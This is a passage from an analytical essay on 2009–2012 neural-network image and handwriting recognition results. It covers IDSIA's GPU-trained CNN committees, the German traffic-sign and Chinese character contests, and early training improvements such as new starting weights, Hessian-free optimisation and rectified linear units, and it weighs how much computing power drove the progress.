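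All the networks in the next table have the same layers and differ only in the number of maps per layer.

| Maps per layer | Random shifts | Average error | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 28.87% | 93 |
| 100 | up to 5% | 20.26% | 111 |
| 200 | up to 5% | 19.90% | 248 |
| 300 | up to 5% | 19.51% | 532 |
| 400 | up to 5% | 19.54% | 875 |

Shifting the images by up to 5%, or about a pixel and a half, reduced the error by 8.6 percentage points and made each epoch only a fifth longer. Tripling the number of maps reduced it by another 0.75 points but made each epoch nearly five times as long. Repeated runs differed by only about 0.2 points, so the gain from size is real, but it had stopped by 400 maps. Training time grew more slowly than the square of the number of maps, since four times as many maps took about eight times as long, although Cireşan and colleagues describe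 the growth as exponential.

The network with 100 maps and shifted images had already matched Coates, Lee and Ng's earlier record of 20.40%. Without the shifts, it was far behind. Training on shifted images helps a network recognize an object that has moved slightly. The group had expected a CNN to need this help less than other networks, but pooling evidently did not provide enough tolerance to such movement.

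In February 2012, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber reported in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* that a larger range of deformations, with rotation, rescaling and shifts of up to 15%, cut the error rate by about three more percentage points. Such networks misclassified about 16% of images when trained on the original colours. They still had 300 maps per convolutional layer, so the earlier networks had not reached the limit of what that width could achieve.

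Krizhevsky's networks show that better design could still reduce error considerably. Without shifts or other deformations, the IDSIA networks had stayed above 28% error, but his GPU program *cuda-convnet* trained a CNN to 18% in 20 minutes. With shifts and mirror images it reached 11% in 75 minutes, about as long as the IDSIA group's 300-map network took for eight epochs. The two groups may have used different GPUs, but the difference would hardly have been large enough to explain these results. Krizhevsky also reports that Jasper Snoek later lowered the 18% to 15% only by finding better training settings for the same network, though such a search takes many runs.

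One likely reason is the choice of activation function. The rectified linear unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope does not shrink for large positive inputs as tanh's does. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, first published in 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) found that a small CNN with these units reached 25% training error on CIFAR-10 about six times as fast as the same network with tanh. This speedup, from changing one line of code, was about as large as the speedup from running a network on a GPU instead of a well-programmed CPU.

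### Toys seen from new angles

NORB tests whether a network can recognise new examples of the kinds of objects it was trained on. LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) photographed 50 toys with a pair of cameras under six lighting conditions, from nine heights and at 36 angles around each toy. The toys are animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars, ten of each. Half of the toys appear only in the training set and the other half only in the test set. The version used here keeps 18 of the 36 angles, and its 24,300 training image pairs show only 25 different toys.

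Cireşan and colleagues tested image shifts and a fixed contrast filter, separately and together. The filter compares the brightness of each point with that of its surroundings. One version responds to light spots on a dark background and the other to dark spots on a light background. The network receives both outputs along with the original images.

| | No shifts | Shifts of up to 5% |
|---|---|---|
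| No contrast filter | 7.86% | 4.71% |
| Contrast filter | 3.94% | 2.53% |

The filter roughly halved the error and the shifts cut it by a little over a third, whether or not the other was used. All four configurations used the same convolutional layers, so the fall from 7.86% to 2.53% did not come from a larger network. The group had described its method's feature extractors as "neither carefully designed nor pre-wired", but it needed a hand-designed filter to break the NORB record. The same kind of filter made results slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and had little or no effect on MNIST.

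Uetz and Behnke had also used a graphics card to set the previous record in 2009. Their paper, *Large-scale Object Recognition with CUDA-accelerated Hierarchical Neural Networks*, reported an error rate of 2.87% for a network whose units each took input from a small area but did not share weights. They also gave the network edges found by fixed filters. Since the two groups had similar hardware, IDSIA's improvement came from design. The improvement was also modest. Single IDSIA runs ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%, with a standard deviation of 0.40 points, so about one run in five would have missed the old record.

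Longer training could not have helped much on NORB. The networks classified all the undistorted training images correctly within three to six epochs, and they needed images of a greater variety of toys. Faster hardware was useful mainly for repeating experiments. Training the largest network for five epochs takes about three hours, and the 250 runs behind the table would have taken about 25 days on a single card, or four years at one sixtieth of the speed.

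In 2012 the group tried a harder version of NORB, with cluttered backgrounds and objects slightly off centre, and this time increased both the data and the network size. Networks trained on 58,320 images had an average error rate of 4.72%. Networks with twice as many maps in each convolutional layer, trained on all 291,600 images, had an error rate of 3.40%, and each epoch took 13 times as long. Nobody trained the small networks on the full set or the large ones on the small set, so the gain cannot be divided between images and computing power. The full set was already available, but earlier groups had not used all of it. Cireşan and colleagues say the speed of their program allowed them to do so.

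### Committees of CNNs

A committee helps because its members make partly different mistakes, which averaging cancels out. Suppose that the error in each member's output has variance v and that the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of the average of M members is then

v (r + (1 − r)/M)

With r = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 0.6v and 35 members reduce it to 0.51v, but no number of members can bring it below 0.5v. With r = 0.2, five members reduce it to 0.36v. Beyond the first few members, making the members more different reduces the variance more than adding similar ones. The committee takes M times as much computation as one network, both to train and to use.

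For MNIST, the 2012 committee had 35 small CNNs. Five were trained on the original digits, and five on each of six fixed-width versions like those the group had made for its MLPs. The individual networks got 0.44% of the test digits wrong on average, and the committee got 0.23% wrong. The five networks trained on the original digits averaged 0.47% error and were hardly better as a committee, at 0.46%. Committees of five networks trained on a single version averaged 0.33%, and including more versions tended to lower the error. Adding 25 networks trained on five other widths did not help, and the 60 together got 0.24% wrong.

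Cireşan and colleagues also trained one network on all seven versions at once. Its error rate was 0.52%, so they concluded that the committee's advantage did not come from having more images. This is a useful control, but a single small network may not have had the capacity to use seven times as much data. They did not train one large network with the computing time of all 35, so the experiment does not show whether a committee was the best use of that time.

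The 23 errors compare with 39 for the pretrained CNN of 2006. By the same rough test, two equally good systems would differ by that much about 4% of the time, so this is better evidence of progress than the 35 errors of 2010. The improvement on the 27 errors of the group's 2011 CNN committee could be chance. An older estimate of human error on these digits is about 0.2%, and many of the 23 errors were on digits with broken strokes or wrong labels.

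Each of the committee's 35 networks took almost 14 hours to train, so training all of them on one card would take about 20 days. The networks were small, so the card's speedup over an ordinary processor was probably near the low end of the group's range. If the speedup was tenfold, each network would have taken about six days on a processor, and 35 ordinary computers could have trained the whole committee in a week.

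On CIFAR-10, a committee of eight networks had an error of 11.21%, while its members averaged 17.42% and the best of them had 15.63%. Coates and Ng had meanwhile lowered the record to 18.50%, so even the average member would have beaten it. Four members were trained on the original photographs and four on versions with adjusted contrast. Most of the networks trained on adjusted images did worse on their own, with errors of 19% to 20%, but they were different enough to be useful to the committee.

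Training eight networks instead of one cut the error by more than four points, even compared with the best of the eight. In the 2011 experiments, widening a network had made each epoch take nearly five times as long and cut the error by less than one point. The eight-network result is the strongest evidence from the IDSIA photograph experiments that more computing power could improve accuracy without more labelled images, though the contrast adjustments also contributed. It is weaker evidence that graphics cards were needed, because separate computers could again have shared the work.

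### Training without pretraining

None of these networks used pretraining. In 2011 Cireşan and colleagues concluded that it was not required given "a labeled dataset of sufficient size", though a year later they added that it might sometimes help, especially on small datasets. Their NORB results support the 2011 conclusion. In 2009 a network built from restricted Boltzmann machines had an error rate of 5.2% with the help of extra unlabelled images, while IDSIA's networks reached 4.71% using shifts alone. But different groups built the two systems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

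In a later experiment on CIFAR-10, described in *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances* (2014), Paine, Khorrami and colleagues trained CNNs with rectified linear units on different numbers of labelled images. They pretrained some of the networks by first training them to reconstruct all 50,000 training images without labels.

| Labelled images per class | Correct without pretraining | Correct with pretraining |
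|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.0% | 55.5% |
| 500 | 64.8% | 68.4% |
| 1,000 | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| 5,000 | 82.7% | 83.6% |

Pretraining raised accuracy by more than eight points with 100 labels per class and by less than one with the full set. When Paine and colleagues left out shifted images, pretraining with all the labels lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The IDSIA networks used tanh, and for those Paine's group cites earlier experiments by Masci, in which pretraining raised accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7% with 100 labels per class and from 77.5% to 78.2% with all 5,000. A network of similar structure with rectified linear units and no pretraining reached 82.7%, a gain about seven times that from pretraining on the full set.

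## The traffic-sign and handwriting contests

On MNIST, NORB and CIFAR-10, the IDSIA group compared its networks with other people's published results, some of them years old and from slower machines. Contests allow a fairer comparison because every team gets the same data and does its own tuning. In 2011 the group won a contest on German traffic signs and one task in a contest on Chinese handwriting, both times with CNNs trained on graphics cards. The wins are good evidence that neural networks could beat the alternatives, but weaker evidence that the networks needed graphics cards, because in the first round of the traffic-sign contest another CNN, probably trained without a graphics card, classified only one or two fewer images correctly than IDSIA's.

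### Photographs of German road signs

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe in *Man vs. Computer* how they built the traffic-sign benchmark. They recorded about 10 hours of video from a car in 2010, in daylight and on different kinds of road, and labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs. Because the car captured many more images of signs it passed slowly, they kept 30 evenly spaced images of each sign and dropped signs with fewer than 30. They also dropped rare types of sign. This left 51,840 images of more than 1,700 signs in 43 classes. The smallest images were 15 by 15 pixels.

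Half of the images were for training, a quarter for an online stage in January 2011, and a quarter for a final at the IJCNN conference that summer. All 30 images of a sign went into the same part, so a program could not score well just by matching an image to a nearly identical training image taken a moment earlier. But the 12,630 images in the final therefore show only about 421 different signs.

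The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark did not score processing time, although a system in a car would have to work quickly. The organisers left it out to keep technical barriers low, which also meant that teams with a lot of computing power could use it without penalty.

For teams without experience in image processing, the organisers supplied ready-made features. The most useful were histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which divide a picture into small cells and record how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. One version describes a sign with 1,568 numbers. The organisers combined these features with a simple classifier, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), as a baseline. It gives every class k a score

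s_k(x) = μ_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ x − ½ μ_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_k + log π_k

and picks the class with the highest one. Here x is the list of features, μ_k is the average list for class k, Σ records how the features vary together within a class, and π_k is the share of training images that belong to class k. Training only requires calculating these averages once, so it takes very little computing.

### A near-tie in the online stage

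More than 20 teams took part in the online stage. They had the training images for seven weeks and then had three days to label 12,569 test images. Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun of New York University entered the network that placed second. The entries below come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*.

| Entry | Correct |
|---|---|
| IDSIA, CNN and MLP together | 98.98% |
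| Sermanet and LeCun, two-stage CNN with 108 features | 98.97% |
| People | 98.81% |
| Sermanet and LeCun, earlier two-stage CNN | 98.59% |
| IDSIA, best single CNN | 98.46% |
| IDSIA, CNN with seven hidden layers, images not normalised | 98.10% |
| SVM on HOG features | 97.88% |
| IDSIA, CNN with six hidden layers | 97.56% |
| Organisers, LDA on HOG features | 96.32% |

The top two entries differed by only one or two images, so nobody could tell which was better. Teams could also see their scores immediately and try again. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues report in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* that a few teams submitted many small variations, so the organisers had to impose a limit of ten submissions during the contest. The leaderboard lists nine entries from IDSIA and six from Sermanet and LeCun, so both top scores are the best of several attempts.

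IDSIA had four of the fastest graphics cards, but it did not win with a large network alone. It also needed hand-designed features and a small network that took little computing power. The winning entry averaged the outputs of one CNN and one MLP. The MLP had a single hidden layer of 200 units and took the organisers' HOG features as input. IDSIA's best CNN entered by itself got about 194 images wrong, and the combined entry got about 128 wrong. The winning pair may have used a different CNN, so the MLP may not account for the whole improvement.

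The second-placed CNN, by Sermanet and LeCun, reached almost the same score alone. An ordinary CNN passes only the output of its last convolutional stage to the classifier. Theirs also passed on the output of the first stage, so the classifier could use fine details as well as larger shapes. What appears to be the same network without this shortcut scored 98.20% on the leaderboard, and the first version with it scored 98.59%. If the networks were otherwise the same, the shortcut removed about 49 errors. Increasing the number of features then removed roughly another 48.

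Both teams improved their scores after the deadline. In their paper on the online stage, Cireşan, Meier and Masci raised their committee's score to 99.15% by training the networks for longer. The extra computation removed about 21 errors with the method and training images unchanged, as one would expect if computing power was the limit. The best single CNN in that work scored 98.73%. Sermanet and LeCun (2011), in *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks*, matched the committee with one network, reaching 99.17% by enlarging it and ignoring colour. Both teams therefore gained something from more computation.

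Sermanet and LeCun also tested their design with random filters, training only the classifier on top. This version scored 97.33%, a full percentage point above the LDA baseline and about half a point below the best SVM. Training the filters as well reduced the number of errors from about 336 to about 104, but a large part of the performance came from the arrangement of the network, which took no training time.

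Not every CNN did well. The best of another team's three convolutional entries scored 94.41%, nearly two points below LDA. The strongest non-neural entry, an SVM, took over 15 hours to train, according to Stallkamp and colleagues, while another method from the same team took about two hours on a single processor core and scored 97.35%. A shortage of a few hours' computing does not explain why the SVM lost, but nobody ran these methods with much more computing power, so the contest can't show how much they would have gained from it.

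### The runner-up's hardware

If Sermanet and LeCun trained on ordinary processors, their near-tie with IDSIA seriously weakens the idea that graphics cards made the difference, but it is unclear what hardware they used. The organisers' report lists IDSIA's equipment as a Core i7-920 computer with four GTX 580 cards, but for Sermanet and LeCun it names only their software, a C++ library called EBLearn.

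The library's history suggests that they did not use graphics cards. EBLearn's list of releases and news dates its first graphics-card code to June 2012, well over a year after the online stage, and describes it as covering only "a few modules". In January 2013, EBLearn's *Optimizations* page still listed just four kinds of operation that could run on a card. The list does not include a step the contest network used, which adjusts each unit's output relative to its neighbours.

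This evidence is indirect. The team belonged to the laboratory that developed EBLearn and could have had private code that it never released. It could also have spread its experiments over many computers, since the library supported training on a cluster. But the team more likely used ordinary processors. The size of its pictures also makes this plausible. Its network took pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, while IDSIA's took 48 by 48, so each filter had less than half as many positions to cover. A good design on small pictures was probably enough to score 98.97%.

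### Twenty-five networks in the final

For the final, the organisers released the labels for the online test set, so teams could train on 39,209 images. IDSIA dropped the MLPs and HOG features and entered a committee of 25 CNNs.

| Entry in the final | Correct | Errors in 12,630 images |
|---|---|---|
| IDSIA, 25 CNNs | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best person | 99.22% | about 98 |
| Average person | 98.84% | about 147 |
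| Sermanet and LeCun, CNN | 98.31% | about 213 |
| Random forest of 500 decision trees | 96.14% | about 488 |
| Organisers, LDA on HOG features | 95.68% | about 546 |

Sermanet and LeCun's network was no longer tied with IDSIA's committee and made three times as many errors. Its score had fallen by 0.66 percentage points since the online stage, but the LDA baseline fell by almost the same amount, so the new images were probably harder for programs, although IDSIA's score rose on them.

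IDSIA had several advantages at once, and only some of them took much computing. The group trained 25 networks, five on the original pictures and five on each of four versions with adjusted brightness or contrast. One of these adjustments sharpened edges, an idea the group took from Sermanet and LeCun. IDSIA also cropped each picture to the sign, while the New York team kept the margin around it. During training, IDSIA shifted, rotated and rescaled every image anew before each pass. Sermanet and LeCun made a fixed set of altered copies in advance, five times the size of the original set. Nobody entered a committee of 25 New York networks, so the final does not show whether one would have done as well.

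The published training times for the committee differ. Stallkamp and colleagues reported that one network took about 25 epochs and two hours to train, or about 50 hours for all 25 networks. Cireşan and colleagues wrote in February 2012 that training the committee took 37 hours on four graphics cards. If all four cards ran throughout, that is 148 hours of card time, nearly three times as much. Both sources report the same accuracy. The group may have trained the networks again with different settings for the later publication.

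Either way, one can estimate how long the job would have taken without a card. The network has three convolutional layers, with 100, 150 and 250 maps. If every map connects to all the maps below it, these layers need about 26, 78 and 22 million multiplications for each picture. Including the additions and the backward pass, training on one picture takes about 0.7 billion operations, and 25 epochs take

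25 × 39,209 × 0.7 billion ≈ 690 trillion operations

At two hours per network, the card performed about 96 billion operations a second. The table compares that with two speeds for a Core i7-920. The lower is implied by the group's own CPU program on NORB, and the higher is half the chip's theoretical peak.

| Hardware and program | One network | All 25, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics card | 2 hours | 50 hours |
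| Processor at half its peak | 4.5 hours | 4.7 days |
| Processor with IDSIA's program | 4 days | 100 days |

With the slow program, one ordinary computer would have needed a hundred days to train the committee. That is a long wait for one contest entry, and it leaves out the networks that the group tried and rejected. But 25 such computers could have finished in four days, and a team with excellent processor code might have needed less than a week on one machine. Half the theoretical peak is optimistic for online training, but a program running at a tenth of the peak would still have trained each network in less than a day.

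By the same arithmetic, LDA takes about 0.2 trillion operations, mostly to work out how 1,568 features vary together over 39,209 images. The committee needed about 17,000 trillion, or roughly 90,000 times as many, and made 68 errors compared with LDA's 546. The organisers found it "striking" that a classifier requiring so little computation did so well. Computing power had not been the obstacle to reaching 95% accuracy, though misreading one sign in 23 would be poor performance in a real car.

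Later entries show that the committee's score could be reached with less computation. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results* page now lists a CNN with three "spatial transformers" in first place at 99.71%, or about 37 errors. Spatial transformers are modules inside the network that learn to crop and straighten the picture before passing it to the next layer. A 2017 system based on filters for arrangements of coloured blobs reached 98.97%, which would have placed it second among the programs in the 2011 final.

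### Better than people at reading speed limits

The traffic-sign contest became famous because a program beat people. The organisers measured human performance with some care, but the result depends on which people the program is compared with and how they saw the signs.

In the online stage, 36 people labelled about 350 images each, so that each image had one human answer. They saw each image at its original size and enlarged, and clicked a button to choose its class. The program then moved immediately to the next image, and some people reported errors from accidental double-clicks. The group scored 98.81% overall. (The organisers' printed table gives 99.81%, evidently a misprint, since the leaderboard gives 98.81%.) For the final, the organisers added a higher-contrast version of each image and repeated the test with 32 people, who averaged 98.84%.

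That average covers people who differed in how careful they were and in how blurry their pictures happened to be. The organisers therefore gave eight people the same 500 images and had the best of them label the whole final test set over several sessions. That person scored 99.22%. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that their method beat humans by a factor of two, which is right for the average person, but the best person made only about 1.4 times as many errors as the committee.

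Stallkamp and colleagues found the committee's lead over the best person statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.014. Their test treats the images as independent, however, and 30 pictures of one sign are not. A single overexposed sign, whose yellow centre had almost vanished, caused more than 15% of the committee's errors, or at least 11 of the 68. If a group of m errors comes and goes together, it adds m² to the variance of the total instead of m. With one group of 11 and 57 separate errors, the standard error of the gap between the committee and the person becomes

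√(11² + 57 + 98) ≈ 16.6

Without the group it would be 12.9. The gap of about 30 errors is then 1.8 standard errors, and two equally good readers would differ by that much about 7% of the time. The true percentage could be higher, since the other errors probably come in groups too. The committee was at least as good as a careful person on these pictures, but the evidence that it was better is weaker than the published p-value suggests.

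The committee did better than the best person on speed-limit signs, which make up about a third of the images. It scored 99.47% on them against the person's 98.32%, or about 22 errors against 71. On all the other signs together, the committee made about 46 errors and the person about 27. The person struggled with tiny pictures in which the digits were hard to tell apart, but made no mistakes on signs more than 45 pixels across. The committee misclassified some signs because of glare, reflections and graffiti that people can easily see past.

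Drivers also see a sign grow larger as they approach it and know what kind of road they are on, whereas the contest used single cut-out pictures. The organisers labelled the signs from the full camera images, and these labels served as the correct answers. The final therefore showed that neural networks could match people at recognising small, real photographs of 43 known kinds of sign. It did not test how well they could find a sign in a street scene.

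### A million Chinese characters

The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran a Chinese handwriting contest at the 2011 ICDAR conference that included two tasks in recognizing single characters. A classifier had to choose among 3,755 classes, compared with 43 for traffic signs. Programs received an image of the finished character in the offline task, and the path of the pen, including the order of the strokes, in the online task.

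IDSIA won the offline task with 92.18% of the characters correct. Zhang, Bengio and Liu (2016), in *Online and Offline Handwritten Chinese Character Recognition*, call this the first use of a CNN for the problem. All the systems in the previous contest, in 2010, had used traditional methods. The typical method, which researchers had refined for decades, split the strokes into eight directions, made a blurred map of each, reduced the maps to 512 numbers and then to about 160, and passed those to a classifier with relatively simple curved boundaries between classes.

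A different kind of method must have won the pen-path task in 2011, because Zhang and colleagues date the first CNN win there to the next contest, in 2013, when CNNs won both character tasks. In February 2012, outside the contest, Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA drew the recorded pen paths as pictures, which discarded the order of the strokes, and trained a CNN on them. It got 5.61% of the test characters wrong, compared with 7.61% for the best earlier method. On scanned characters, the error rates were 6.5% and 10.01%.

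The IDSIA group had about 939,000 training characters from 240 writers, more than fifteen times the size of MNIST. One epoch took 3.4 hours on a graphics card. On "a normal CPU", only running the network forward over the training set took 27 hours, and the group estimated that full training would take more than a year. The method was the same as for digits and traffic signs, and the data was available to anyone, so the obstacle without a card was training time. Of all the IDSIA results, this is the clearest case of computing power limiting what researchers could try.

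The estimate of a year is doubtful. With the backward pass and weight updates, training takes roughly three times as long as a forward pass alone, so an epoch on their processor would have taken about 81 hours, or 24 times as long as on the card. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that the card could train a network "within a few days". If that means three to five days, the same training would have taken two to four months on the processor, whereas a year on the processor corresponds to about 15 days on the card.

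The CPU program was also slow, as it had been in the group's other comparisons. If the maps are fully connected, the network needs about 75 million multiplications per character. The program took 27 hours for a forward pass over the training set, which would mean it ran at 1.4 billion operations a second, less than 2% of a Core i7-920's theoretical peak. A program that reached 10% of that peak would have finished a full training epoch in about 14 hours, four times as long as the graphics card took. Training that took a few days on the card would then have taken two or three weeks on the CPU.

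That much time is an obstacle for a contest with a deadline, though it is much less than a year. The estimate also assumes programming that the group had not done and perhaps did not want to do. The graphics card made the experiment possible for IDSIA in 2011, with the programs it had, but a laboratory with expert programmers and a room full of processors could have run the same experiment without one.

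Knowledge of Chinese writing later replaced some of the computation. Zhang and colleagues gave an 11-layer CNN the old direction maps instead of the raw image. They set new records for both tasks with a single network and no deformed training images, although combining several networks and training on deformed images had been "crucial" to the best results of earlier systems. Their network also used newer training methods, so the maps don't account for all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that the CNNs of 2011 and 2013 had spent part of their computing time learning what specialists already knew about strokes.

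### Recurrent networks in 2009

Neural networks had won handwriting contests two years earlier, probably without graphics cards. At ICDAR 2009, networks built by Alex Graves, a former doctoral student of Schmidhuber's, won three contests on connected handwriting, in French, Arabic and Farsi. A program reading connected handwriting has to find where each letter begins and ends as well as identify the letter.

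The networks were recurrent, which means that the hidden units at each step receive their own previous outputs as well as the new input:

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the list of hidden outputs, W and U are tables of weights, and b is a list of offsets. A graphics card helps less with such a network than with a CNN, because step t cannot start until step t − 1 has finished. The card can still do the work within a step in parallel or process several lines of text at once. No direct evidence shows what hardware the winning entries used, but Graves wrote RNNLIB, his software for such networks, for ordinary processors.

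Two improvements in method made these networks work. The vanishing gradient is especially bad in a recurrent network, because an error at the end of a line of text has to travel back through every step. Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds memory cells that change by

c_t = f_t c_(t−1) + i_t g_t

where g_t is new information, and f_t and i_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set. They control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new information to add. An error signal that passes back along the cell is multiplied by f_t at each step. If f_t stays at 0.99, more than a third of the signal survives 100 steps.

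The second was connectionist temporal classification (CTC), from 2006. At every step the network gives a probability to each letter and to a blank. A rule then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks, so that "cc-aa-t" becomes "cat". Training raises the total probability of all the sequences that reduce to the right word. People therefore only have to supply the text of each line, without marking the position of every letter, so training data takes much less work to produce.

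A group with a slow computer could have used both improvements, though it would have taken a long time. By contrast, IDSIA's 2011 networks differed from a CNN of the early 1990s mainly in their size, max-pooling and use of deformed images. The 2009 contests are therefore better evidence that progress had been limited by training methods, while the Chinese character results are better evidence that it had been limited by computing power.

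## Separating compute from data and training methods

IDSIA trained an old kind of network on new hardware. Over the same two years, researchers in Montreal and Toronto worked out what had been going wrong in the old training method and published three remedies: better starting weights, a stronger optimiser and a simpler activation function. Each made deep networks easier to train without pretraining, and none strictly needs a graphics card. They are the best argument that training methods had been the obstacle. But some of them helped most where training images were unlimited, and the researchers behind at least one had used a graphics card.

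### Starting weights

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010), Glorot and Bengio trained MLPs with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units. Much of the work used Shapeset-3×2, a program that generates unlimited small images, each containing one or two triangles, parallelograms or ellipses for the network to name. Because no image repeats, the network can't succeed by memorising, and a high error means that training itself has failed.

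The common practice was to draw each weight at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the layer below. Such weights have a variance of 1/(3n). Early in training tanh is nearly a straight line, so a layer multiplies the variance of the signal passing through it by about

n × Var(W) = n × 1/(3n) = 1/3

The typical size of the signal therefore falls to 58% at each layer, and to about 6% after five. The error signal shrinks in the same way on its way back. Keeping the forward signal steady requires n_in × Var(W) = 1, where n_in is the width of the layer below, and keeping the error signal steady requires n_out × Var(W) = 1, where n_out is the width of the layer above. Glorot and Bengio compromised:

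Var(W) = 2/(n_in + n_out)

For two layers of 1,000 units, this means drawing weights from −0.055 to 0.055 instead of −0.032 to 0.032. Cireşan and colleagues had used a range close to the wider one in their nine-layer network.

The usual account of vanishing gradients was incomplete. The change to a weight depends on the signal from the layer below multiplied by the error passed back from the layer above. With the old starting weights, the lowest layers had strong signals and weak errors, and the highest layers had the reverse, so the weight gradients were about the same size in every layer at the start of training. Problems appeared later, when the gradients in different layers began to differ in size and the tanh units saturated (got stuck on the flat ends of the curve) one layer after another, from the bottom up, for reasons Glorot and Bengio could not explain.

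Logistic units did much worse than tanh units. At first the lower layers produce nothing useful, so training pushes the outputs of the top hidden layer towards zero, which reduces their effect on the prediction. Zero is at the steepest part of the tanh curve but at the flat end of the logistic curve, where hardly any of the error signal passes back to the lower layers. A logistic network with four hidden layers escaped from this state after about 100 epochs, and one with five never did.

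| Test error, five hidden layers | Shapeset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small photographs from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, old starting weights | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% | 70.66% |
| Tanh, old starting weights | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.90% | 70.58% |
| Tanh, new starting weights | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% | 68.57% |

The new starting weights nearly halved the error on Shapeset, but they cut it by only two or three percentage points on photographs and about a tenth of a point on digits. Deforming the digits had cut the error of IDSIA's small networks by more than a point. Better starting weights corrected a real fault but did not make MLPs good at recognising photographs.

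The same experiments provide a better measure of the effect of data and compute. When Glorot and Bengio used only 100,000 Shapeset images for training, a five-layer tanh network with the new weights got 50.47% wrong, and an SVM got 59.47% wrong. With unlimited images, the error of such a network fell to 15.60%. Fresh images and longer training together cut the error by 35 points, about three times as much as the new weights did. Glorot and Bengio chose the learning rate after 5 million updates of ten images each. At about six operations per weight per image, that many updates would take roughly 1.5 × 10^15 operations, or ten hours on a Core i7-920 running at half its theoretical peak. With a program as slow as IDSIA's processor code, they would take nearly nine days, and every setting tried needed its own run.

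### A stronger optimiser

Ordinary training, known as gradient descent, uses the same step size in every direction. Take an invented error function of two weights:

E = 50x² + 0.005y²

The curvature is 100 in the x direction and 0.01 in the y direction. A step size of 0.01 brings x to zero in one step, and anything above 0.02 makes x swing back and forth by growing amounts. But at 0.01, each step shrinks y by only 0.01%, so y needs about 23,000 steps to fall to a tenth of its value. The error would drop sharply and then appear to stop falling, which could be mistaken for a local minimum. Newton's method divides the slope in each direction by the curvature and reaches the minimum in one step.

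Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, argued that the local minima of deep networks were mostly valleys of this kind. Newton's method was out of reach because it needs the Hessian H, a table of the curvature for every pair of weights. One of the networks in these experiments had about 2.8 million weights, so its Hessian would have had 8 trillion entries. Martens avoided building the table by using the fact that its product with any direction d costs only one extra gradient:

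Hd ≈ (∇E(w + εd) − ∇E(w))/ε

Here w is the list of weights, ∇E is the gradient of the error and ε is a tiny number. The standard conjugate gradient method then uses up to a few hundred such products to find a good step. Martens used an approximation of H that is safer because its curvature is never negative. Training rarely took more than 200 of these large steps, whereas gradient descent takes tens of thousands of steps.

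He tested the method on deep autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and then rebuild it from them. In 2006 Hinton and Salakhutdinov had used these networks to demonstrate pretraining. The table gives the squared error of the rebuilt images, and the figures for digits include a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

| | Pretraining, older optimiser | Random start, Martens's optimiser | Pretraining, Martens's optimiser |
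|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn curves, training images | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Drawn curves, test images | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Digits, training images | 2.07 | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Digits, test images | 2.61 | 2.55 | 2.28 |

On the curves dataset, the test error fell to a quarter. Martens had also run the older procedure for many more epochs than its inventors had, and for far longer than his own method, but it improved only slightly. This is about the clearest evidence from the period against the compute explanation, because the new method did better with less computing.

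On digits, the new optimiser fitted the training images better, but from a random start it barely beat the older method on test images. Adding pretraining helped more. Once the optimiser could fit the training images well, the remaining limit was apparently how well those 60,000 images represented other digits.

The method also required a lot of computation. If each step on digits took 200 products, each over 7,500 images, then 200 steps took the equivalent of about 300 million image passes, nearly twice as many as IDSIA's largest MLP had needed. Martens ran everything on a graphics card.

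### Rectified linear units

The third remedy was the rectified linear unit, which outputs max(0, x). Nair and Hinton arrived at it in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2010) by asking how to make an on/off unit carry more information. They imagined replacing the unit with infinitely many copies that share the same weights but are progressively harder to switch on, with offsets of −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and so on. The expected number of copies that are on is very close to log(1 + e^x), which is near zero when x is very negative and near x when x is large. The function max(0, x) approximates this and takes little computation.

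A rectified unit has a slope of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The slopes of ten active units therefore do not shrink an error signal passing back through them, whereas the slopes of ten logistic units would shrink it at least a million-fold. The weights along the path also affect the signal's size, so the starting weights still matter.

Nair and Hinton tested single layers of 4,000 units on the cluttered version of NORB:

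| | On/off units | Rectified units |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 23.0% | 17.8% |
| Pretraining | 18.7% | 16.5% |

Changing the type of unit removed more errors than pretraining did, although the lowest error rate, 15.2%, came from two pretrained layers of rectified units. The researchers tried 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units in the first layer, found that more were always better, and suspected that even more would help, so they were still short of compute after improving the method. On the same benchmark, published error rates were 43.3% for an SVM and 7.2% for a CNN. The CNN had the advantage of larger images, but convolution probably mattered more than either pretraining or the new unit.

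In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) ran a wider comparison. Their datasets included NISTP, which has distorted letters and digits in 62 classes, and again the cluttered version of NORB.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NISTP | NORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, no pretraining | 1.57% | 52.62% | 36.46% | 19.29% |
| Tanh, pretraining | 1.16% | 50.79% | 35.89% | 17.66% |
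| Rectified, no pretraining | 1.43% | 50.86% | 32.64% | 16.40% |
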